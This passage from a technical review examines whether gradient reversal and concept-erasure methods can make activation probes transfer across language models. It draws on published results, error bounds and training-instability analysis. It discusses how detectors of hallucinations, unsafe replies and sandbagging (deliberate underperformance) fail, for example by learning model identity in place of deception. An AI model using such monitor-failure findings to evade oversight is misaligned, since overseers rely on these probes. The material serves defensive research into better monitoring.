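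The last row of the table shows that the same losses can make a detector fail. Yang and colleagues moved the alignment layers into the detector, so that the discriminator read the class probabilities directly. This left only the query images to hide the architecture. The discriminator's loss did not settle, the target loss stayed high, and AUROC fell almost to 50% even on seen architectures. By comparison, MNTD, which has no alignment layers, scored 90.7% on these architectures under BadNets. The detector probably failed because no choice of queries could hide the architecture and still reveal the backdoor. Both losses were active in this test, so the adversary may not be the only cause.

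It is less clear whether the full version removes architecture information from its features. Yang and colleagues support the claim that it does with two-dimensional plots in which the architectures overlap. Both these plots and the discriminator's error rate can miss much of the architecture information that remains. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026), a study of listeners' short responses in conversation, warns that a discriminator's accuracy can fall to chance under gradient reversal while a newly trained discriminator still recovers the hidden attribute.

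### Direct evidence from language models

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that applies gradient reversal to language-model activations, treating each model as a domain. The search may have missed one, but there is no known direct evidence on whether the method works on probes.

The nearest case is *EAGLE* (2024), a detector of machine-written text. It treats each language model as a domain and combines gradient reversal with a contrastive loss, which shapes how close examples lie in feature space. Like ArcGen, it trains without data from the target domain. But it takes its features from the finished text, not from the activations of the models that wrote it.

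*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) applies gradient reversal within a single language model, where the two domains are material the model should forget and material it should retain. The reversal layer worked less well than training the classifier and the language model in alternating phases. The paper suggests this is because the classifier's loss and gradient are small when the two kinds of material are easy to tell apart, which is when the correction to the language model should be strongest.

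Other work connects several language models in different ways. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) fits linear adapters on matched texts, and *Beyond Token Probes* (2025) places adapters in front of a shared network.

Results from Deng and colleagues indicate the baseline an adversary would have to improve on. They trained hallucination detectors on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested them on the third, using eight models and seven benchmarks in total. To give all activations the same width, they spread the entries out and filled the gaps with zeros, which does not align the bases. Four existing detectors that read internal signals averaged between 49.8% and 51.8% AUROC. When only the benchmark changed and the model stayed the same, they scored between 63.7% and 68.0%. Training on more than one family was therefore not enough to make the detectors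 transfer to another.

Deng and colleagues' own detector, CHORD, averaged 80.4% with meta-learning and 72.7% with ordinary training. At each step, the meta-learning holds out one source model and favours updates that also help on that model. Replacing the meta-learning with a model discriminator, and changing nothing else, would directly test gradient reversal, with these two scores as reference values.

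### What carries over from ArcGen

| Feature of ArcGen's setting | Does it hold for probes on language models? |
|---|---|
| The domain of every training example is known | Yes. We know which model produced each activation. |
| Matched examples exist across domains | Yes, and they cost less. The same text can run through every model, whereas ArcGen needs a new network for each example. |
| Every domain has the same share of positives | Only if the labels describe the text. Models differ in how often they make errors or produce unsafe replies. |
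| All inputs have the same length and order | No. Activations differ in width and basis. |
| The detector works on an unseen domain without fitting | Not with adapters. A new model needs its own. |
| Each domain contains hundreds of networks | No. Each domain is usually a single model. |

A detector can make serious errors if the share of positive examples in its training data differs between models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors to recognise sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from text. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed different models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise the model. ArcGen's training set rules out this shortcut because half the networks of each architecture have a backdoor.

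The shared output format is probably ArcGen's largest advantage over a probe. Entry 14 of the probability vector refers to the same query and the same class in every network, regardless of the network's internals. But the format depends on the number of classes, so Yang and colleagues have to retrain ArcGen for networks with a different number. For language models, the closest equivalent is to run every model's text through one reader model, as Obeso and colleagues did.

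The number of networks in each domain affects what the discriminator can learn. ArcGen's discriminator has to recognise ResNet18 from 512 networks with different weights, so it must rely on traits that these networks share. If the domains are five individual language models, the discriminator can rely on any peculiarity of each model, including the arbitrary basis it acquired in training. The encoder then learns to hide the peculiarities of those five models, and a sixth may have different ones even if it shares an architecture with one of them. Using several independently trained models of each architecture would be closer to ArcGen's design, but few developers release such sets of large language models.

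## What the adversary misses: recovering and erasing a removed attribute

Gradient reversal has a built-in measure of success, the discriminator's accuracy, but the features can still contain information about the domain when that accuracy falls to chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder until its discriminator was guessing, froze the encoder, and trained a new classifier on its features. The new classifier still recovered some of the information that the encoder should have hidden.

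### Recovering attributes from tweets

For the sake of fairness, Elazar and Goldberg wanted text features that carry no information about an author's race, gender or age, so that a decision based on the features can't depend on those attributes. Their encoder was a small recurrent network that turned a tweet into one vector. A classifier used the vector to predict either whether the tweet was positive or negative, as judged by emojis they had removed from it, or whether it had mentioned another user. The discriminator received the vector through a gradient reversal layer and predicted the attribute. They used dialect as a stand-in for race. Each experiment had about 160,000 training tweets, split evenly on both the task label and the attribute, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

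The new classifier, called the attacker, had the same architecture as the discriminator and was trained on the same tweets. The table compares its accuracy on encoders trained with and without the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
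| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The discriminator ended near 50% in all four cases. For sentiment and race, it scored 49.0%, while the attacker reached 56.0%. The adversary removed only part of the attacker's advantage over guessing, from 16% for gender to 59% for race in the sentiment task.

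Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had failed to remove the information even from its training tweets, so overfitting does not explain the failure. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, where the attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

A more likely cause is that the encoder only has to fool the discriminator's current weights. If several directions in the feature space reveal the attribute, the encoder can hide the one the discriminator currently uses and leave the others intact. When the discriminator adjusts, the encoder changes again. The attacker is trained after the encoder is fixed, so it can find whatever information remains. Rare words may also contribute. Tweets whose race label the attackers consistently predicted correctly contained rarer words than the others, and Elazar and Goldberg suspect that training updated these words' vectors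 too seldom to remove the information about race.

It is less clear how far the recovered information generalises. *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, a follow-up by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, found that the attacker did poorly on new samples from the same source and on new domains. Yet the 2018 paper reports 59.7% for sentiment and race on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, higher than the original 56.0%. The two results are compatible if a new attacker was also trained on the new tweets, because an attacker can then learn correlations that hold in one sample but not in the next.

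### Larger, heavier and multiple discriminators

Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways to strengthen the adversary. They gave the discriminator more hidden units (500 to 8,000 instead of 300), varied λ between 0.5 and 5, and trained against two, three or five discriminators at once. The table gives the attacker's accuracy for the best setting of each method.

| Adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
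|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (one discriminator, 300 units, λ = 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best larger discriminator | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Best group of discriminators | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting was best for all three attributes, and none reduced the attacker's accuracy to 50%. The figures also make the removal look somewhat better than it was, because each is the lowest of several. Increasing the adversary's capacity sometimes made removal worse. With 5,000 hidden units in the adversary, the attacker recovered age with 60.2% accuracy, higher than with no adversary. Five discriminators worked best for two of the three attributes, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task.

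Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the discriminator's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that an external classifier has to verify it.

### The test for model identity

Likewise, when a probe is meant for several models, a discriminator at chance does not show that the shared features no longer identify the model. To test this, we freeze the adapters and any shared layers, run new texts through every model, and train a new classifier to predict which model produced the features. For each text, the features from all the models should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a classifier that has memorised a text from training will tend to predict the wrong model for it in testing, and the features will seem to reveal less about the model than they do.

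A reasonable test uses at least one linear classifier and one as large as the discriminator, each trained from several random starts. Features trained at λ = 0 give the baseline, like the encoders without an adversary in the table of tweets. If all the new classifiers fail, we know only that classifiers of these kinds fail on this amount of data. If one succeeds, the probe may still transfer well, as the denoising features for product reviews did. The test checks a claim of invariance, so the probe's accuracy on the target model still has to be measured separately.

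### Erasing an attribute by projection

Another approach is to leave the encoder alone and edit its finished features. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection for this purpose. It repeats two steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the features h. Call its weights w.
2. Replace every h by h − (w·h / w·w) w. This removes the component of h along w, so the classifier gives every example the same score.

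The next classifier trains on the projected features and has to use a different direction. The procedure stops when no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than guessing. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their removal method to word vectors to hide whether a word is associated with men or women. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They had expected this because the method targets only linear classifiers.

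Most of the 35 rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced them with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means. This hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, as measured by changes in the nearest neighbours of random words.

The means matter because the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's mean. If both groups have the same mean, every linear score has the same average in both. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (such as logistic loss). The converse also holds, so equal means are necessary and sufficient for protection against linear classifiers.

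LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues developed in 2023, makes the means equal while changing the features as little as possible on average. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all features and Σ their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the space so that the features vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that is linearly related to the attribute, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. With two models whose means differ by the vector δ, the formula becomes

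r(h) = h − s(h) δ, where s(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The score s(h) is a single number for each activation, and its average differs by exactly 1 between the two models. Subtracting s(h) times δ from each activation therefore reduces the difference between the models' means by δ. With five models, the differences between the means span at most four dimensions, and LEACE removes them all at once, without an adversary, λ or repeated training.

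The guarantee covers every linear classifier, but only on the data used to compute μ, Σ and δ. It does not cover non-linear classifiers. He and colleagues measured both gaps on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image encoders. On the fitting data, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 50% in every case. The construction guarantees this result, so it provides no evidence about anything else. Linear classifiers reached 54% to 55% on new photographs, and small neural networks reached 86% to 90%.

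LEACE has to be applied after the adapters have finished training. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that an encoder that keeps training can move the private information into directions that a fixed projection leaves untouched. The paper addresses this by refitting the projection every five epochs.

LEACE also can't align two bases. In the first section's example, model A stores a concept along (1,0) and model B along (0,1). Both models have a mean of (0,0), so LEACE changes nothing and the transferred probe stays at 50% accuracy. A non-linear classifier could still identify the model every time by checking which coordinate is larger in absolute value. A discriminator with a hidden layer could detect this difference, which LEACE leaves in place, and push the encoder to remove it, but removal isn't guaranteed.

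### Two causes of the same difference

Suppose adapters have mapped activations from models A and B into a shared two-dimensional space, where their means differ by (4,0). LEACE will remove the first coordinate. How much useful information this loses depends on why the means differ.

In the "offset" case below, model B's activations are shifted by 4 and the property of interest lies along the second coordinate. In the "unequal rates" case, the models represent everything identically, but the property occurs in 10% of model A's examples and 90% of model B's. For example, the property could be "the reply is unsafe", with B much less safe than A. The second coordinate in this case is 1 or −1 at random. Both cases use equal numbers of examples from each model.

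| | Offset | Unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives in A and B | 50% and 50% | 10% and 90% |
| Positives in A | (0, 1) | (5, ±1) |
| Negatives in A | (0, −1) | (0, ±1) |
| Positives in B | (4, 1) | (5, ±1) |
| Negatives in B | (4, −1) | (0, ±1) |
| Mean of A | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Mean of B | (4, 0) | (4.5, 0) |
| Best probe before erasure | w = (0,1), AUROC 100% | w = (1,0), AUROC 100% |
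| First coordinate after erasure | always 2 | always 2.5 |
| Best AUROC after erasure | 100% | 50% |

In the offset case, erasure removes only the difference between the models. In the unequal-rates case, there was no difference to remove, since a probe trained on A would already have worked perfectly on B, and erasure destroys the property itself. LEACE makes the same edit in both cases because it uses only the means and the covariance, which don't show where the difference comes from. An adversary can cause the same error, because a discriminator that reads the first coordinate can identify the model 90% of the time in the unequal-rates case.

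We could instead subtract each model's own mean, as in the training recipe for gradient reversal. In the offset case this works as well as LEACE. With unequal rates, the first coordinate becomes 4.5 for A's positives, −0.5 for A's negatives, 0.5 for B's positives and −4.5 for B's negatives. The property is still recoverable, but the gap between B's positives and A's negatives shrinks from 5 to 1, so a little noise would mix them up. The edit also adds information about the model, because A's positives, which were indistinguishable from B's, now lie 4 away from them. Subtracting means is therefore safe only if the models have similar shares of positives.

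EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, a post on a variant of LEACE that uses each example's true label, warns that the edit can increase the information a non-linear classifier can extract, because it depends on the label. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues observed this side effect with a method that subtracts the difference between group means. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network recovered the hidden attribute better from the edited features than from the unedited ones, by 7 to 14 AUROC points.

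### The measured cost of a correlation

Real data usually lie between the two cases. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the correlation between sentiment and dialect in a set of labeled tweets. When both dialects were equally common among positive and negative tweets, nullspace projection lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of the original 84% came from using dialect as a shortcut, but 67% is well below the 75% that remained in the balanced data, so the projection removed more than the shortcut.

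A similar loss occurs with LEACE on the chest X-rays. He et al. used 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. In our setting, the tube corresponds to the model's identity, and the diagnosis to the property the probe should detect.

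| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

The linear probe lost 17.6 points after LEACE. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. A probe that monitors a single model doesn't make the equivalent comparison, because it ranks only that model's inputs. But the linear probe's AUROC also fell among images without a tube, from 88.6% to 80.8%. The neural network lost only 2.1 points, so most of the diagnostic information was still there in a form that a linear probe can't use.

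The last column shows the remedy that He and colleagues propose, which removes only the differences in means between groups with the same diagnosis. In our example, it compares A's positives with B's positives and A's negatives with B's negatives. With an offset, both comparisons give (4,0), so the edit removes the first coordinate as before. With unequal rates, both give (0,0), and the edit changes nothing. On the X-rays, the remedy avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did within each diagnosis.

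Fitting this version requires examples of both classes, labeled for the property, from every model, so it can't be used when the target model has no labels. Once fitted, it needs no labels. It also helps little when the correlation is weak. Across the face photographs, where most attribute pairs were only weakly related, its advantage over LEACE was under one AUROC point and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

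He and colleagues also prove that no linear edit can fully avoid the conflict. Suppose a linear probe scores positives 5 points higher than negatives on average, and its average score within each class is the same for both models. If the models' shares of positives differ by 80 percentage points, their overall average scores must differ by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. LEACE requires this difference to be 0, so the probe must either lose its signal or give the models different average scores within at least one class.

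### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

Later work has tried to protect against non-linear classifiers too, with partial success. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions similar, not only their means. The attribute becomes harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions, and in some settings recovery falls nearly to chance. However, a projection that keeps few dimensions may also discard much of the information a probe needs.

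Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti argue in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) that earlier methods fail because they miss some of the non-linear dependence between features and attribute. Their method removes the dependence gradually and tracks how much useful information remains at each stage. It preserved more of that information in features from more capable models, which they say is because those models separate the attribute more cleanly from everything else.

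In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce features that are statistically independent of an attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from these features and the attribute's value. If the independence is complete and the reconstruction perfect, the features are guaranteed to contain everything in the activation except the attribute, and no classifier can recover the attribute from them. If the attribute were the model's identity, changing its value at the decoder would translate one model's activation into another's. Simai and colleagues tested attributes such as gender but did not try this.

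Their proof does not show that training reaches these ideal conditions, so a fresh classifier is still necessary. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of the rest of the content. In simulations, small departures from this assumption did little damage. The departure is large in the example above, because the property is part of the content and occurs nine times as often in one model as in the other. In that case, no method can both keep all the information about the property and completely hide the model's identity.

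## What invariance costs in accuracy and why training can be unstable

An encoder that hides which model produced an activation can make a probe less accurate, even if it hides this perfectly. The drop in accuracy depends on how often the property being probed occurs in each model and on which activations the encoder treats as equivalent.

### Two bounds on a probe's errors

Ben-David and colleagues proved the bound behind domain-adversarial training in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of data grows, it is

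target error ≤ source error + divergence + joint error

The source error is the share of source examples that the probe gets wrong. Any two probes of the permitted kind may make different predictions in some region of feature space, which contains some share of the source's features and some share of the target's. The divergence is the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs of such probes. The joint error is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single probe can achieve.

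The proof compares our probe with the ideal probe, the one that achieves the joint error. Wherever our probe is wrong on the target, either the ideal probe is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most the divergence, and their rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these quantities gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 5%, the divergence is 10 points and the joint error is 2%, the target error is at most 17%.

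Training on labels reduces the source error, and the adversary reduces the divergence. Nothing in the objective reduces the joint error, because measuring it requires target labels. The encoder can increase the joint error, since all three terms depend on the encoder's features.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (label distance − feature distance)²

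The bound holds whenever the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The label distance compares how often the property occurs in the two domains, and the feature distance compares the encoded features. A successful adversary reduces the feature distance to 0, which raises the minimum total error to half the square of the label distance. If the probe makes no mistakes on the source, all of this error falls on the target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls algorithms of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

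Zhao and colleagues show that the same bound holds when each domain has its own encoder, so it also applies to adapters.

### One threshold for two models

Suppose a probe has to flag wrong answers from two language models. Model A gets 20% of its answers wrong and model B gets 50% wrong. The label distance is then 0.27, and if the features are identical, the lower bound on total error is 3.7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always the tightest, and counting gives a much larger minimum here.

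The share of answers that a probe flags as wrong equals the share that are wrong, plus its false alarms, minus its misses. If it flags a share q of a model's answers, it therefore misclassifies at least |q − 20%| of all answers for A and |q − 50%| for B. When the features have the same distribution in both models, any classifier that reads them flags the same share of answers in both.

| Share flagged in both models | Fewest mistakes on A | Fewest mistakes on B | Sum |
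|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 50 points |
| 20% | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| 35% | 15% | 15% | 30 points |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 50 points |

The two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, whichever threshold we choose. If five models get 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of their answers wrong, and the probe must flag the same share of each model's answers, the best share to flag is 30%. The probe then misjudges at least 12% of answers on average.

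The ranking within each model can still be perfect. Suppose the probe's scores range evenly from 0 to 1 for both models, and wrong answers make up the top 20% of scores for A and the top 50% for B. The two score distributions are identical, so a discriminator given only the score does no better than chance. Yet every wrong answer scores above every correct answer from the same model, so AUROC is 100% for both.

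A single threshold for both models does badly on the same scores. At 0.8, the probe makes no mistakes on A but misses 60% of B's wrong answers. At 0.5, it makes no mistakes on B but flags 37.5% of A's correct answers. A benchmark that reports AUROC separately for each model would not show this problem. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both models would lower AUROC to about 95%, because some of A's correct answers score above some of B's wrong ones.

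Using a separate threshold for each model removes these mistakes. Half of B's answers are wrong, so we flag the half with the highest scores. This requires an estimate of how often B is wrong, and a random sample of 100 labelled answers is enough to estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Invariance affects thresholds first, but it can also make the ranking worse. In the example, the encoder scored some of A's correct answers higher than the rest but kept them all below A's wrong answers. It can do this only if the features contain some gradation, such as how doubtful each answer is. If they show only "correct" or "wrong", the encoder can match the two models by scoring 30 of A's 80 correct answers, chosen at random, like A's 20 wrong ones. AUROC for A then falls to 81%.

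The conflict doesn't arise if the labels describe the text and every model reads the same texts. If the labels describe a model's behaviour, we can discard examples until every source model has the same share of each label. For example, if we keep 200 wrong and 200 correct answers from each model, the encoder can make the features identical across models without forcing any mistakes. We can't do this for a target model whose examples are unlabelled.

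### Class swapping

Even when both domains have the same share of positives, the encoder may not match positives with positives. Zhao and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. The source examples are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. The target examples are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels only the points between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no mistakes in either domain.

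Now suppose an encoder adds 1 to every source example and subtracts 1 from every target example. Both domains then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But the source positives lie above 0.5 and the target positives lie below it, so any classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, and its two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier with no source error therefore gets every target example wrong, even though the divergence is also 0. The encoder has raised the joint error from 0 to 100%.

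An adapter can cause the same failure by reversing one sign. Suppose model A represents true statements at 1 and false ones at −1, with equally many of each. An adapter for model B could place B's true statements at 1 and its false ones at −1, or the other way round. Both placements produce the same distribution and the same domain loss, so without labels from B, the adapter's random starting weights may determine which one it learns. The probe's AUROC on B is 100% with the first placement and 0% with the second.

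The discriminator can detect a swap when the classes are unequal in size. If 20% of the statements are false in both models, a swapped adapter would put 80% of B's statements where A has only 20%. Balancing the classes protects against the threshold problem but removes this difference. Real features have other asymmetries that may help the discriminator, such as one class being more spread out than the other.

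Such partial mismatches may explain why an adversary can raise average accuracy but lower it for particular classes. *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training* (Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy for each class on VisDA-2017, a benchmark for transfer from computer renderings to real images. Ganin and colleagues' adversary raised the mean over twelve classes from 52.4% to 57.4%, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 51.9% on plants and from 79.7% to 65.1% on motorcycles. The figures don't show which classes the network confused, so they can't confirm that mismatching was the cause.

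A few target labels are enough to detect a complete swap. If a swapped probe classifies only 20% of the target's examples correctly, the chance that it gets more than half of a random sample of 20 right is less than one in a thousand. Training on these labels, or on paired inputs, can also prevent a swap.

Another remedy is class-conditional alignment, in which the discriminator compares the models within each class, much as in the erasure method of He and colleagues. The discriminator can then detect a swap, because a swap would place B's positives where A has none. The 30-point minimum also disappears. The overall distributions are allowed to differ, so a common threshold can flag 20% of A's answers and 50% of B's.

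Without target labels, this method has to rely on guesses. CDAN (the conditional domain adversarial network), for example, gives the discriminator the label classifier's predictions along with the features. If the match has swapped the classes, the predictions on the target are swapped too, so they can't correct it.

### Accuracy with and without an adversary

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, used a testbed called DomainBed to compare nine training methods on seven collections of images, each divided into domains. They tested on one domain at a time and trained only on the others. The test domain corresponds to a language model whose activations were not used in training, except that images need no adapters. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random choices of settings. They ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks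 in total.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings such as λ: using held-out images from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and using labelled images from the test domain. They don't consider the last a valid benchmark, since test-domain labels are supposed to be unavailable. The table gives mean accuracy over the seven collections. CORAL, in the last column, matches the means and covariances of the features without an adversary.

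| How the settings were chosen | No alignment | Adversary | Class-conditional adversary | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training domains | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 63.9% |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

The adversary lowered mean accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 points. More than three quarters of the largest loss came from two collections based on MNIST digits. On rotated digits, accuracy without the adversary averaged 98.0% in all three runs of the study, but with it the average was 89.1%, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The loss on the other five collections averaged 0.8 points. The 2.6-point loss therefore seems to come more from occasional training failures, caused by poor settings or unlucky random starts, than from a consistent loss of accuracy due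 to invariance.

Results are much better when training includes unlabelled images from the target. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. In the results that Rangwani and colleagues compiled, training on one style and testing on another gave a mean accuracy of 46.1% without adaptation and 57.6% with the adversary. All twelve pairs of styles improved, by 8 to 17 points. In DomainBed, the adversary lowered accuracy on Office-Home from 67.5% to 65.4%. The DomainBed experiments used three source styles instead of one, no target images and a carefully tuned baseline, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

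For pretrained language models, the difference is smaller still. In Wright's experiments with DistilBERT, the adversary changed the scores by less than one point on both tasks. He points out that large pretrained transformers often generalise well across domains even though their features still reveal the domain, so adding an adversary can improve them little.

A more recent comparison tests invariance where it should be most useful. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on data from two sources. About 20% of the texts from one source were positive, compared with about 80% from the other. They reversed these shares in the test data, so a classifier that had learned to infer the label from the source would fail.

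The experiments used three collections: clinical notes labelled for drug abuse, clinical notes labelled for the patient's death, and online posts labelled for hate speech. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of source and label where the classifier is least accurate, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
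| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Adversary | 85% | 36% | 52% | 57% |
| Class-conditional adversary | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| CORAL | 85% | 40% | 49% | 58% |
| Repeating examples from rare groups | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding examples from common groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Neither adversary improved the mean. The class-conditional result is disappointing because Tan and colleagues derive its objective as a necessary condition for robustness to this change. Discarding data until label and source were no longer correlated raised the mean by 8 points. The same can be done for probes whenever the source models have labels, and any comparison with an adversary should include it. Discarding data can't align different bases, though, so a probe would still need adapters or some other map between the models.

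Tan and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy on the original mix of texts poorly predicted its accuracy after the reversal. The size of the change in shares was a much better predictor, explaining 86% to 97% of the variation on the three collections. A probe's owner can apply this by resampling a labelled test set at several shares of positives and measuring how quickly accuracy falls.

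Longer training can also reduce accuracy on the target. Zhao and colleagues trained the original network with gradient reversal on four transfers between three collections of digits. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually declined while source training accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the lower bound, since the digits occur at different rates in each collection, but unstable training could produce a similar curve. Without target labels, there is no direct way to see when target accuracy has peaked.

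### Why training is unstable

Ordinary training updates every weight to reduce the same loss, so with small enough steps the loss falls until it levels off. Adversarial training has no such shared loss. Whenever the discriminator improves, the encoder's task changes, and the encoder's response then changes the discriminator's task.

A game with two weights shows the problem. The encoder has one weight, x, and the discriminator has one, y. The encoder is trained to lower the product x·y, and the discriminator is trained to raise it. The balance point is at x = 0 and y = 0. With learning rate μ, each step of gradient descent changes x by −μy and y by +μx. Each step is at a right angle to the line from the weights to the balance point, so the weights end slightly further away and spiral outward. At μ = 0.1, their distance from the balance point grows by 64% in 100 steps.

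Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse the full method as a game between three networks: the encoder, the label classifier and the discriminator. They look for a local Nash equilibrium, a point where none of the three can reduce its own loss by a small change to its own weights. Near such a point, the weights move inwards at some rate a and circle at some rate b. When b is larger than a, their condition for gradient descent to settle is

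learning rate < 2a / (b² − a²)

In ordinary minimisation b is 0, so this ceiling doesn't arise. In one of the paper's examples, a is 3 and b is about 99, which gives a ceiling of about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, but its formula gives a tenth of that.) The faster the networks circle, the smaller the steps have to be and the longer training takes. The analysis assumes that training starts near an equilibrium and uses all the data at every step, neither of which is usually true.

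How fast the networks learn relative to each other also matters. With two domains, the size of the gradient from the discriminator's output depends on the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct domain.

| Probability assigned to the correct domain | Discriminator's loss | Size of the gradient at its output |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |

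If the discriminator learns too fast, it assigns a probability near 1 to the correct source model for every example, and the encoder receives hardly any gradient. This is a serious risk for probes because activations from unrelated language models are easy to tell apart at the start. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the encoder can change the features until the discriminator assigns a high probability to the wrong model. The gradient is then largest, even though the encoder should stop moving the features in that direction. The discriminator's loss has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep increasing it by moving them further.

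A larger λ makes both problems worse once the discriminator's gradient is large, but a small λ may leave the domains unaligned. This is one reason to raise λ gradually. Training can also depend on the random seed. For example, vec2vec, an adversarial method for translating between text embeddings, fails completely with some seeds.

The adversarial method's accuracy can depend heavily on the set-up. On VisDA-2017, Rangwani and colleagues list its accuracy as 57.4%, while Acuna and colleagues get 71.7% with a tuned version that uses a smaller network. The two papers may average over the classes differently, but this is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap.

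### Better steps and smoother minima

Acuna and colleagues recommend replacing gradient descent with a Runge–Kutta method, a standard tool for following a curved path in small steps. The simplest version has three stages:

1. Compute the gradients of all three networks at the current weights.
2. Take a trial step and compute the gradients again at the new position.
3. Return to the starting weights and take the real step with the average of the two gradients.

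The trial step shows how the direction is about to turn. In the game with x and y, at μ = 0.1, the distance from the balance point grows by only 0.1% over 100 steps, instead of 64%. The method adds no new settings, and each step took less than twice as long in their implementation.

On VisDA-2017, it raised the accuracy of the original adversarial method from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a newer adversarial method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, and training took 10,500 steps instead of 29,500. Each of the new steps computes two sets of gradients, so total computation fell by a little under a third. Acuna and colleagues also raised the learning rate, and for the original method they changed the batch size to 128, so the better steps may not explain the whole gain.

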